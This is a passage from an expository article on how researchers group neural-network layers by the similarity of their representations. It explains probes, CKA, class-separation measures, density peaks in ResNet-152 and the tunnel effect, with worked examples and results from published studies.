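# Grouping neural-network layers by the similarity of their representations

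## Layers, representations and the scores used to compare them

A neural network is a computer program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on many examples. Most networks in use are deep, meaning that an input passes through dozens of processing steps, called layers, one after another. Nobody assigns each layer a job, so after training it is an open question what each one contributes and whether the network needs all of them.

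A common way to group layers is to record each layer's output, score how similar the outputs are, and group consecutive layers whose outputs score as similar. Engineers use the groups to look for layers they can delete, since a shorter network takes less compute to run. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs, use them as a rough map of the computation, with each group as a stage. Both uses depend on what the scores measure, which is narrower than similarity in the everyday sense.

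### From layers to the residual stream

A layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list. In an image classifier, the first layer takes in the pixel values of a picture, and the last outputs one score for each class, such as "cat" or "truck". A layer's representation of an input is the list of numbers it outputs for that input. For a thousand pictures, a layer's representations form a matrix with a thousand rows, one per picture, and one column for each of the layer's output numbers, which are called units. Every similarity score below is computed from matrices of this kind.

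In the simplest design, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that such plain networks got worse beyond a certain depth. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, a plain 34-layer network made more errors than an 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%), and it did worse on its own training images too. In principle the deeper network could have copied the shallower one and let the extra layers pass their input along unchanged. Training did not find that solution. The remedy was the residual connection, which adds the input of a few layers to their output:

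y = F(x) + x

Here x is the input and F(x) is what the layers compute from it. If it is best to leave x unchanged, training only has to push F(x) towards zero. With these connections, the 34-layer network had a lower error rate than the 18-layer one (25.0% against 27.9%). He et al. also observed that the learned F(x) is generally small. When a layer adds only a little to its input, its output resembles that input, whatever the layer adds.

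Transformers, the design behind today's language models, use residual connections throughout. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. Each layer then has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a small network that processes each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the vector that passes through the layers the residual stream. At any depth, it is the embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Because the stream can have thousands of dimensions, layers can add to it in separate directions without disturbing one another.

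A transformer layer therefore has two objects to compare. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, distinguish the accumulated state after the layer from the layer's update, which is the state after the layer minus the state before it. Two neighbouring states share every earlier term of the sum, so they can look almost the same even when the updates have nothing in common.

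### Scores that need class labels

Separability scores measure how well a representation keeps inputs of different classes apart, so they require class labels. The most widely used is the accuracy of a linear probe. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed these probes as a general tool. The researcher freezes the network so that probing doesn't change it, collects one layer's representations, and trains a linear classifier on them. For each class, the classifier computes a weighted sum of the layer's numbers, and it picks the class with the largest sum. The layer's score is the classifier's accuracy on examples held back from training.

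A probe's score can rise with depth even though, in a plain chain of layers, no layer can add information about the input that the previous layer's output lacked. Alain and Bengio explain that the form of the information matters as well as its content. They print a photograph of a lion beside a page of raw computer code for the picture. The code contains more information, but only the photograph would help a person on the savannah recognize the lion in time. A probe likewise measures the information that a weighted sum can extract.

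Other separability scores use distances and need no extra classifier. Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (*How deep is deep enough?*, 2018) rescale every unit to the same spread, then subtract the average distance between inputs of different classes from the average distance between inputs of the same class. After normalisation, the score is 0 for randomly shuffled labels and −1 for perfect separation. Two well-separated clouds of points score −0.72, and two overlapping ones score −0.14. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020) uses the Fisher ratio, which measures the separation of the class averages relative to the spread within each class.

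Schilling and colleagues prefer distances to accuracy because measuring a hidden layer's accuracy requires adding and training a classifier, so the result depends on the classifier as well as the layer. This objection is fair, but their stronger one, that the added classifier distorts the network, does not apply to a probe trained on frozen representations.

### Scores that need no labels

Similarity scores compare two layers with each other. The simplest is cosine similarity. For one input, take the vector u from one layer and v from another, multiply them entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, turn it into an angular distance:

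d(u, v) = (1/π) · arccos( u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) )

This score runs from 0 (same direction) through 0.5 (right angles) to 1 (opposite directions). They compute it on the last token of each text, the only token whose vector depends on the whole text, and average over many texts. *FinerCut* (2024) points out that the score ignores vector length, so two vectors of very different lengths count as identical if they have the same direction. The score also requires both layers to have the same number of units, with matching meanings, which is a reasonable assumption along a residual stream but a poor one in most other places.

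Linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA, avoids the problem by comparing relations between inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for this purpose, and the recipe has three steps. Start with the matrix X of one layer and subtract from each column its average. Then multiply every row with every other row, which gives a table of how alike each pair of inputs is in that layer. Do the same for the matrix Y of the other layer, and take the cosine similarity between the two tables, each read as one long vector. A shorter formula gives the same number:

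CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1, and the two layers may have different widths.

CKA stays the same when all of a layer's vectors are shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same constant, when its units are reordered, and when the whole space is rotated or mirrored. Stretching one direction relative to the others does change the score. Gahtan and colleagues state that the score is exactly 1 only when one centred matrix is a rotated or mirrored and uniformly rescaled copy of the other.

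Kornblith and colleagues intended centered kernel alignment (CKA) to change when a representation is stretched more in some directions than in others. Older scores based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignore such stretching, so they give a direction with little variance as much weight as one with a lot. More seriously, ignoring it also leaves them unable to tell representations apart once the layers have at least as many units as there are inputs.

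To compare the scores, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of the same design from different random starting points. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network was its counterpart. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, and between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time with the CCA scores. On transformers, all the scores did reasonably well, and CKA lost its advantage. So CKA does capture something consistent about a layer's position in an image classifier, but this test doesn't show whether two layers with a high score do the same work.

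### An example with four inputs

A small example shows how much the two families of scores can differ. Suppose there are four inputs and two yes-or-no features, x and y, coded as 1 and −1. Layer A contains only x, while layer B contains x and also y at a tenth of the size.

| Input | x | y | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0.1) |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | (1, −0.1) |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | (−1, 0.1) |
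| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | (−1, −0.1) |

All columns already average zero. The dot product of x with itself is 4, and the dot product of x with y is 0, so the numerator of the CKA formula is 4² = 16. The norm in the denominator is 4 for layer A and the square root of 4² + 0.04², or 4.0002, for layer B. The score is 16 / (4 × 4.0002), about 0.99995.

A probe trained to predict y scores 50% on layer A and 100% on layer B, even though the similarity score shows no difference between them. In layer A, inputs 1 and 2 have the same representation but different labels, as do inputs 3 and 4, so any classifier gets exactly one of each pair right, which is no better than chance. In layer B, the sign of the second number always determines the label.

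If layer B holds y at full size, CKA drops to 16 / (4 × √32), about 0.71, because it depends on how large the new feature is. The probe still scores 100%, since it tests whether the feature is present.

In residual-stream terms, layer B is layer A with an empty second slot, plus an update of 0.1 or −0.1 in that slot. The angular distance between the two states is about 0.03 for every input. The CKA between state A and the update alone is 0. Distance-based separability also makes the classes in layer B look mixed, because inputs with the same y are 2 apart on average and inputs with different y are only 1.1 apart. Rescaling each unit, as Schilling and colleagues do, changes these averages to 2 and 2.4, which makes the separation visible.

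If layer B had only layer A to work from, it could not contain y, because A gives inputs 1 and 2 the same number. In a transformer, attention can bring y in from another token. In a plain chain of layers, the example works if layer A instead holds x and a tenth of the product xy. These two values determine y, but a linear probe for y gets at most three of the four inputs right. If the next layer turns the product back into y, the probe's accuracy rises to 100%, and the CKA between the two layers is 0.9999.

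The reason is that CKA gives more weight to directions with more variance. Kornblith and colleagues show that it adds up the overlaps between the main directions of the two layers, weighting each overlap by the product of the variances in the two layers. A feature at a tenth of the size has a hundredth of the variance, so in this product it counts for a ten-thousandth. A theorem by Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, gives a second explanation. They prove that linear CKA equals the normalised average agreement between the best linear readouts of two layers, over a broad range of possible prediction tasks and with a penalty on large weights. Layers A and B agree on the task of predicting x but do not agree at all on predicting y, and this disagreement has little effect on the average.

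This problem is probably not limited to examples with small numbers. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a string of 32 bits. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether four other bits contained an odd number of ones. The networks learned both perfectly, and each feature had its own output, so neither mattered more than the other. Yet *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the last layer before the outputs, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for around 5%. If each feature occupied a single direction, CKA would weight the easy one about a hundred times more heavily. On a related similarity score, networks trained on both features were very similar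 to networks trained on the easy one alone. These comparisons are between separate networks, so they do not show how often neighbouring layers of one network differ in ways that such scores miss.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that a measured CKA score holds only for the inputs sampled, unless those inputs determine the whole task. In the example, a researcher who tried only inputs 1 and 4, where x and y coincide, would get a CKA of exactly 1 even with y at full size.

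Low scores can mislead too. In an experiment in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026), a large enough perturbation of 2% of the data points reduced CKA to nearly zero, although the other 98% were identical in both sets.

### Reading a similarity matrix

To group layers, researchers usually compute CKA for every pair of layers in a network and arrange the scores in a square table, the similarity matrix. Rows and columns both run from the input to the output, and the entry in row i and column j is the score of layers i and j. The matrix is symmetric, and its diagonal entries are all 1 because every layer is identical to itself. Papers usually show the matrix as a heatmap in which high scores are bright, so a run of consecutive, similar layers appears as a bright square on the diagonal. Such a run is a layer group, and the point where one group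 ends and the next begins is a boundary.

We can extend the four-input example to a complete matrix by adding layer C, which holds a tenth of x and all of y, and layer D, which holds only y. The last two rows give the accuracy of a linear probe for each feature.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| **B** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| **C** | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
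| **D** | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe for x | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Probe for y | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The matrix shows two clear groups, A with B and C with D, and a sharp boundary between B and C. But a probe can read the same two features in B and C, and only the sizes of those features differ. The features a probe can read change only within the groups, where y appears between A and B and x disappears between C and D. The example is extreme, and real matrices need not behave this way, but the arithmetic allows it.

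Real matrices also contain patterns that come from the architecture. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, found a checkerboard pattern in image classifiers with residual connections. The bright and dark squares alternate because representations recorded just after the residual addition resemble one another more than they resemble those recorded partway through a block. Very large networks can show block structure, a large bright square spanning many layers. Where the squares are less obvious, an algorithm is needed to divide the layers into groups.

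### Similar, removable, part of one stage

People draw three different conclusions from a bright square, often in the same breath:

1. Two layers have similar representations.
2. The network can do without one of them.
3. Both belong to one stage of the computation.

The matrix supports only the claim of similarity, and only for the inputs and score used to compute it. The following cases test whether similarity also supports the other two claims, either of which can fail while the other holds.

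Whether a run of layers can be removed depends on how the rest of the network responds to the deletion. Gromov and colleagues set out the usual argument for removing layers. If the state after a run of layers equals the state before it plus a small change, then deleting the run gives the next layer almost the same input as before, and the network's output should hardly change. They expect deletions near the input to do more damage because the error passes through more layers on its way to the output.

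The claim "should hardly move" holds only if later layers respond weakly to the small difference. In the four-input example, that difference is 0.1y. A later layer that multiplies it by ten to output y depends on it completely, while a network that only has to output x does not need it. The CKA is 0.99995 in both cases. A layer that adds y at full size lowers the CKA to 0.71, but the network can still do without that layer if no later layer uses y.

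Whether a layer can be removed depends on the test used and on whether the model is retrained afterwards. Gromov and colleagues could remove a large share of the layers of some language models with little effect on their performance on general-knowledge questions, but removing any layers made the models worse at mathematical word problems.

Claiming that layers share a stage requires evidence about what they do. Layers that do different things can still have similar states, since each layer in a long run can add a different small thing to a large common stream. Layers can also share a stage without having similar states. Lampinen and colleagues use the example of deciding whether exactly one of two switches is on by first working out whether at least one is on and whether at least one is off, then combining the two answers. A layer holding the two partial answers and a layer holding the final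 one are consecutive steps of a short computation, but the linear CKA between them is about 0.45 over the four possible settings of the switches.

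## Does class separation grow steadily or in steps?

Pictures of cats and trucks overlap almost completely in raw pixel space but are far apart in the last layer of a good image classifier. If the classes separate in a few large steps, the layers between two steps form natural groups, but if every layer contributes about equally, any boundary between groups is arbitrary. Researchers have tracked the separation with three quite different measures, and each gives a curve of a different shape.

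### Three phases in the Generalized Discrimination Value

Schilling and colleagues named their distance-based score the Generalized Discrimination Value, or GDV. For a layer with m units, the formula is

GDV = (W − B) / √m

W is the average distance between inputs of the same class, and B is the average distance between inputs of different classes. Both are measured after centring each unit's activations and dividing them by twice their standard deviation. Distances grow with the square root of the number of units, m, so dividing by √m makes wide and narrow layers comparable.

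A lower GDV means better separation. Suppose there are two equally large classes, and each unit has one value for all inputs of one class and a different value for all inputs of the other. Rescaling turns these values into 1/2 and −1/2, so W is 0, B is √m and the GDV is −1. With ten equally large classes, the GDV cannot go below about −0.75, even if every class shrinks to a single point, because ten points with a fixed overall spread cannot all be as far apart as two points can.

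Schilling and colleagues trained 15-layer perceptrons, networks in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. They trained each network on one of three sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) or colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). The GDV curves had up to three phases.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
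| Early layers without a clear fall | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Layers of rapid fall | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GDV at the end of the rapid fall | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

On MNIST, class separation improved steadily from the first layer and then levelled off. On CIFAR-10, the first five layers did not improve separation, and some made it worse. Schilling and colleagues suggest that hard data need preparatory transformations, which recombine the classes before later layers can separate them. On that reading, a CIFAR-10 network has one boundary after layer 5 and another after layer 10.

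On CIFAR-10, though, the GDV improves by only about 0.07, starting from about −0.03 for the raw pictures. Schilling and colleagues also applied random linear transformations to 10,000 artificial data sets, and these alone changed the GDV by up to about 0.1 in either direction. Multiplying by a random square matrix almost never destroys information, and a linear probe can undo it. Those data sets had at most ten dimensions, and the GDV may well be less sensitive in layers with hundreds of units. Still, a slightly worse GDV in an early layer does not necessarily mean that the classes have become harder to tell apart.

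The curve also depends on the classes used for scoring. When Schilling and colleagues scored an ImageNet-trained residual network on classes from another photograph collection, the rapid fall did not appear in any of its 175 layers.

More surprisingly, CIFAR-10 networks with 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers all followed the same curve. Shallower networks stopped earlier on the curve rather than compressing all of it into fewer layers. The three-layer network stopped in the stretch where class separation did not improve in deeper networks.

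### A constant factor per layer

A much simpler pattern appears in the work of He and Su (2023), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*. Their measure, which they call separation fuzziness, divides the scatter within classes by the scatter between them:

D = Tr( S_W · S_B⁺ )

S_W is the covariance matrix of the inputs around their class averages, and S_B is the covariance matrix of the class averages around the overall average. ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which works like division here but ignores directions where the class averages do not differ. Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

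With a single unit, D is the variance within classes divided by the variance between the class averages. For example, if one class has the values 1 and 3 and the other has −1 and −3, the class averages are 2 and −2. The variance within each class is 1 and the variance between the averages is 4, so D is 0.25. If the next layer moves the points to 1.5, 2.5, −1.5 and −2.5, the variance within each class drops to 0.25 and D drops to 0.0625.

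The law states that each layer multiplies D by about the same factor ρ, so that after l layers

D_l ≈ ρˡ · D_0

and the logarithm of D falls along a straight line. In one 20-layer network, ρ was 0.818. Starting from a D of 100, the law then gives 81.8 after one layer, 13.4 after ten and 2.2 after nineteen. It takes about three and a half layers to halve D.

This curve is straight on a logarithmic scale, so if the law holds, the measure gives no natural place to divide the network. On an ordinary scale, the curve drops steeply and then flattens, with the first layer removing 18.2 and the nineteenth only 0.5, and the bend could easily be mistaken for a boundary.

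A steady process of this kind can even produce the three phases of the GDV. Take two equally large classes and many independent units, all with the same gap between the class averages and the same spread within each class. Let f be the variance within classes divided by the variance between them. The GDV is then approximately

GDV ≈ ( √(2f) − √(2f + 4) ) / ( 2√(1 + f) )

This formula gives −0.14 and −0.70 for the two pairs of point clouds on which Schilling and colleagues measured −0.14 and −0.72. If every layer divides f by ten, the law holds exactly, because D is proportional to f when the number of units is fixed.

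| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1000 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| GDV | −0.00 | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.37 | −0.76 | −0.93 | −0.98 |

In this model, the GDV stays flat, then falls quickly and levels off, even though every layer does the same thing. A flat start or a plateau in a GDV curve is therefore weak evidence for separate stages. An early rise, as in some of the CIFAR-10 networks, is stronger evidence, because steady improvement cannot produce it in this model.

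### How well the law holds

He and Su trained plain networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers on Fashion-MNIST, using three common training algorithms. The correlation between the layer number and the logarithm of D ranged from −0.997 to −1.000, where −1 means a perfectly straight falling line.

These numbers are impressive, but the test was an easy one. The networks had only 1,000 training images, shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. For each network, He and Su tried five or seven learning rates (the size of the adjustments during training) and kept the one that fitted the law best. Correlation can also be close to −1 when a curve falls unevenly. If each of the last ten layers in a 20-layer network lowered the logarithm of D three times as much as each of the first ten, the correlation would still be −0.97. Even at −0.997, the later steps could be a third larger than the earlier ones.

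One of He and Su's counterexamples supports the same point. They trained the first ten layers of a 20-layer network with the rest frozen, then froze those and trained the last ten. They present the resulting network as breaking the law, though its correlation was −0.971. Both this network and a normally trained one classified all their training images correctly, but the normal one classified more new images correctly (23.85% against 19.67%).

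The law emerges only during training. Before training, D may even grow with depth. Early in training, the layers near the input improve fastest, and the later ones then catch up. In a 20-layer network, the straight line emerged after about 100 of 600 passes through the training images. Without batch normalisation, a standard step that controls each unit's average and spread during training, the pattern was often unclear even in networks that had trained well. On test images, the law held only approximately.

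Whether the law holds also depends on the architecture. He and Su found it in plain networks on CIFAR-10, and in two older convolutional designs, AlexNet and VGG, after adjusting filter sizes and channel numbers. In small residual networks it did not hold from layer to layer, but it did when they treated each residual block (the two or three layers bridged by one residual connection) as a single unit. They conclude that the block is the right module for interpreting such networks. That may be so, but choosing the unit that makes the steps equal weakens the test of the law. The law was less clear in the deeper ResNet18, even when measured by block, and was absent in BERT, a language model.

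The two measures give roughly similar estimates of how much depth a data set needs. He and Su got the lowest final D with 6, 10 and 12 layers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the rapid fall of the GDV ended after 5, 7 and 10 layers. But the measures imply different effects of adding layers. In He and Su's account, ρ depends on depth and can move closer to 1 in a deeper network, so each layer adds less separation. In networks that share one GDV curve, a given layer adds the same separation however deep the network is.

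### Training settings can move the steps

He and Su argue that equal steps make the total reduction in D more robust to disturbances. The total reduction is the product of all the layers' factors. If a disturbance changes every factor by the same small amount, the product changes least when the factors are equal. For example, two layers can reduce D to a sixteenth with factors of 1/4 and 1/4, or with 1/2 and 1/8. A disturbance of ε changes the product by about 0.5ε in the first case and 0.625ε in the second. This explains why equal steps might be useful, but not why training would produce them, and He and Su concede that real disturbances are unlikely to be uniform.

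Mathematical results so far cover linear networks, which have no nonlinear step between layers. These results use a simpler ratio, the total variance within classes divided by the total variance between class averages. The change of measure matters because, as He and Su note, linear transformations leave their D roughly unchanged, so a linear network would hardly separate the classes by that measure.

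To see why, suppose a layer has two units, and the averages of two classes are 1 and −1 in the first unit and equal in the second. Within each class, the units vary independently, with a variance of 0.25 in the first and 4 in the second. D doesn't depend on the second unit and equals 0.25, while the simpler ratio is 4.25. A linear layer that halves the second unit leaves D at 0.25 but cuts the simpler ratio to 1.25.

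*The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (Yaras, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that each layer multiplies the simpler ratio by at most 2(√K + 1)ε², where K is the number of classes and ε is the scale of the initial weights. The proof requires orthogonal input data and a special starting point. With five classes and an ε of 0.1, every layer shrinks the ratio at least fifteenfold. The steps can still be unequal, since one layer could divide the ratio by 20 and the next by 200. The paper's experiments used an ε of 0.5, which gives a limit of 1.6, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the ratio shrinks at all. The curves were still close to straight, so the theorem does not fully explain them.

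The formulas in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) imply that, to a first approximation, each layer multiplies the ratio by 1 − r/N, where N is the layer width and r compares the between-class variance of the targets with that of the final representation. For a given r, doubling the width halves the fraction by which each layer reduces the ratio.

Nonlinear networks are less orderly. Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, write that "just as many networks do not abide by" the law. They varied the strength of the nonlinearity and the amount of noise in training, mainly in networks trained on MNIST. They set the nonlinearity by how much each unit shrinks negative values, and raised the noise through wrong labels, higher learning rates, smaller batches of images, or dropout (switching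 off random units).

The layers near the output did most of the separating when nonlinearity was strong and noise was low, while the layers near the input did most of it when nonlinearity was weak and noise was high. Between these extremes, each layer contributed equally, and these networks were also the most accurate on test images.

To explain this, Shi and colleagues compare a network to a row of blocks on a rough surface, linked by springs. One end of the row is fixed, and a force pulls at the other. The stretch of each spring represents the separation achieved by one layer. Without friction, all the springs stretch equally. Friction on each block resists some of the pull, so the springs near the fixed end stretch less, just as early layers separate the classes less in a strongly nonlinear network. Shaking loosens the blocks and evens out the stretch. If friction is stronger in the backward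 direction, enough shaking makes the springs near the fixed end stretch the most.

The model reproduces the measured curves well, but it is an analogy that Shi and colleagues do not derive from the equations of training. The experiments matter more for grouping layers because they show that the same network design, trained on the same pictures, can separate its classes early, late or evenly, depending on settings such as dropout. A bend in the curve may therefore reflect how the network was trained more than the parts of the task.

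Even when class separation grows steadily overall, its components can follow different trends. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, 2023) reports that almost all of the reduction in variance within classes happened in the earlier layers, while the angles between class averages kept widening with depth. Plotting only the variance within classes would suggest a boundary between an early phase and a plateau, which the angles would not show.

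### Density peaks in a 152-layer network

The strongest evidence for steps comes from a bigger network and harder data. In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020), Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues studied ResNet-152, a 152-layer residual network trained on ImageNet. They recorded its representations of 90,000 photographs, 300 from each of 300 classes, and looked for density peaks, regions where many representations lie close together.

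Finding the peaks requires no class labels:

1. For each image, find its 30 nearest neighbours in the layer's representation. The closer the thirtieth neighbour, the higher the density at that image. The volume in this calculation uses the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which nearby points really vary. This is typically between 10 and 100, even where the layer has around 100,000 units.
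2. Mark an image as a peak if it is denser than all of its neighbours and does not belong to the neighbourhood of any denser image.
3. Assign every other image to the same peak as its nearest denser neighbour.
4. Find the densest point on the border between two peaks, like the pass between two mountains. If a peak does not rise clearly above the pass, merge the two. At the published settings, a peak has to be roughly three times as dense as the pass.

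Doimo and colleagues compared the peaks with the labels only afterwards. Doimo's doctoral thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), extends the analysis and supplies some of the figures below. The last column gives the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well the peaks match the 300 classes. It is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match.

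| Layer | Main density peaks | Neighbours of the same class | Match with the classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Light images; dark images | near 0 | near 0 |
| 34 | A single peak | near 0 | near 0 |
| 97 | Mostly animals; mostly objects | near 0 | near 0 |
| 142 | The same two, with 97% of all images | 10% | near 0 |
| 145 | Groups such as dogs, arachnids and four-wheeled vehicles | 20% | 0.02 |
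| 148 | More groups, such as birds and ships, and some single classes | 50% | 0.12 |
| 151 | Groups splitting into single classes | 70% | 0.4 |
| Output | About one peak per class | 83% | about 0.55 |

The early layers erase the division into light and dark images, which doesn't help classification. At layer 34, a few very plain pictures, such as blobs on an even background, are close to most of the others. One of them is among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 images. By layer 97, two broad peaks have formed, one mostly of animals and one mostly of objects. The separation is poor, with a Rand index of at most 0.22. These peaks last until layer 142 and then break up, first into groups of related categories and then into single classes.

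The order in which the groups form is still visible in the output. When Doimo and colleagues joined the final peaks by the height of the passes between them, the animal classes formed a tree that separated mammals from other animals, then grouped dogs, birds, reptiles and insects, and placed similar dog breeds next to each other. The network had been trained only on individual labels for these 300 classes and the rest of ImageNet, with no information about how the classes are related.

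Class separation looks much more like a sequence of stages than steady growth, but some of the sharpness comes from the method. The dip between two groups can deepen gradually over many layers, but step 4 doesn't register the separation until the dip crosses the threshold. In an example from the thesis, a pooling layer in the network VGG19, which shrinks the representation by keeping only the largest values, moved two broad peaks closer together without mixing their images. The algorithm merged the peaks, and the match with animals and objects dropped sharply.

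The number of density peaks also depends on how density is estimated. Doimo and colleagues used 30 neighbours for every image and found four peaks at the input of ResNet-152. The analysis in the thesis, where the number of neighbours varied from image to image, gave 49 peaks, although most held only a few images.

The share of neighbours with the same class has no such threshold, and it also rises late and fast, from 10% to 70% in nine layers. In the middle of the network, it takes 20 to 30 layers to replace half of an image's neighbours, while layer 142 alone replaces 45% of them. The late change is therefore real by this measure, but it is spread over several layers rather than being a single jump, because the nine layers belong to three residual blocks and each block contributes part of the rise.

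Its location may also be due to the network's architecture. Layer 142 is the last one before the network reduces the resolution of its internal images, and Doimo found unusually large changes in the neighbourhoods at other such points too. Even in an untrained ResNet-152, pooling moved about a fifth of the images from very large clusters into smaller ones.

Architecture cannot be the whole explanation, because the untrained network did not form the many late clusters that the trained one did. The data also made a difference. When Doimo trained the same design on CIFAR-10, the share of same-class neighbours started to rise at layer 34, another point where the resolution drops. The architecture may therefore determine where boundaries can form, while the difficulty of the data may determine which one stands out.

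### Smooth and sharp curves from the same network

Linear CKA gives a different result for the same network. Doimo computed the CKA between each layer of ResNet-152 and the output, using 5,000 ImageNet images. CKA rose steadily from the early layers on, with no sudden change near layer 142.

The two results are compatible because the measures work at different scales. Linear CKA compares the arrangement of all the images at once, so it already reflects the broad division into animals and objects in the middle layers. That division is still present in the output, so the middle layers resemble the output. The neighbour measure changes only when an image's nearest neighbours change, which happens late in the network.

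Gaussian CKA, a variant of CKA, can show either a gradual or a sharp transition in the same network. It replaces the dot product of two inputs with a number that shrinks quickly as the distance between them grows, and a width setting determines how close two inputs must be to count. When Doimo set the width to a fifth of the average distance between nearest neighbours, the curve resembled that of the neighbour measure. Smaller widths made the transition sharper, so the sharpness of the boundary depended partly on the researcher's choice of width.

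The accuracy of linear probes on the 300 classes also rose gradually, almost in a straight line, through ResNet-152 and was highest at the end. Their accuracy on the easier task of telling animals from objects stopped improving around layer 124. A linear classifier could pick out many of the classes well before they formed density peaks, because it needs only a direction along which the classes differ, whereas a density peak needs a sparsely populated gap around it.

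On the same measure, AlexNet and VGG19 behaved much like ResNet-152, with most of the change close to the output. A Vision Transformer, which applies the transformer design to patches of an image, changed more evenly across its 24 blocks. Some single-class peaks appeared well before the end, and by block 12 about 40% of an image's neighbours shared its class. The share levelled off at around 58% between blocks 15 and 19, then rose to 75%. All the blocks have the same width and none reduces the resolution, which fits the idea that such reductions sharpen the boundaries in the other networks. The comparison does not prove this, because the designs differ in many other ways.

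In a transformer trained to generate images without class labels, the share of same-class neighbours rose to 35% at layer 20 and fell back to zero by the end of the network. A network that has to produce pixels does not need to keep the classes apart in its last layers.

Whether class separation grows in steps therefore depends on the measure, even within one trained network. The boundary at layer 142 of ResNet-152 describes well where ImageNet images acquire neighbours of their own class. But linear probes could already use much of the class information before that layer, and linear CKA with the output gives no reason to divide the network there.

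## Layers after separability has stopped improving

In ResNet-152, the accuracy of linear probes rose almost all the way to the output. In many smaller image classifiers, it levels off much earlier, sometimes before the halfway point, and the remaining layers seem to contribute little. *The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) divides such networks into two groups of layers. The first, called the extractor, makes the classes linearly separable. The second, called the tunnel, compresses the resulting representations and passes them on to the output. These names describe what each group does, which a flat accuracy curve cannot establish.

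### Where the plateau begins

Masarczyk and colleagues train a linear probe on every layer and place the boundary at the first layer whose probe reaches 95% of the whole network's accuracy. They also report the result for 98%. They trained perceptrons, VGGs and residual networks (ResNets) on CIFAR-10, the 100-class CIFAR-100, or CINIC-10, which adds downscaled ImageNet images to CIFAR-10.

| Network | Data | Boundary at 95% | Boundary at 98% |
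|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

In VGG-19, both thresholds give the same layer, so the curve does bend there. In ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, the stricter threshold moves the boundary by nine layers, more than a quarter of the network.

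A probe can also satisfy the 95% rule while its error rate is well above the network's. If a network's final accuracy is 93%, a probe satisfies the rule at 88.35%, so the layers after the boundary could still reduce the error rate from 11.65% to 7%, a cut of about 40%.

The biggest change after the boundary is in the rank of the representations, roughly the number of directions in which they vary. Masarczyk and colleagues measure this by counting the directions whose variance is more than a thousandth of the largest variance. In the perceptron and VGG-19, this count fell to about the number of classes. Inputs of the same class moved closer together while the class averages moved apart. The pattern was less clear in ResNet-34, where the rank was higher throughout and spiked at layer 29, the end of one of its residual stages.

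The drop in rank doesn't always mark the same boundary. In *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026) found no clear split by rank in perceptrons with 10 and 12 layers, where often only the last layer had a much lower rank. They trained for 300 passes through the data, whereas Masarczyk and colleagues trained for 1,000, which may explain some of the difference.

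### Depth, width and the number of classes

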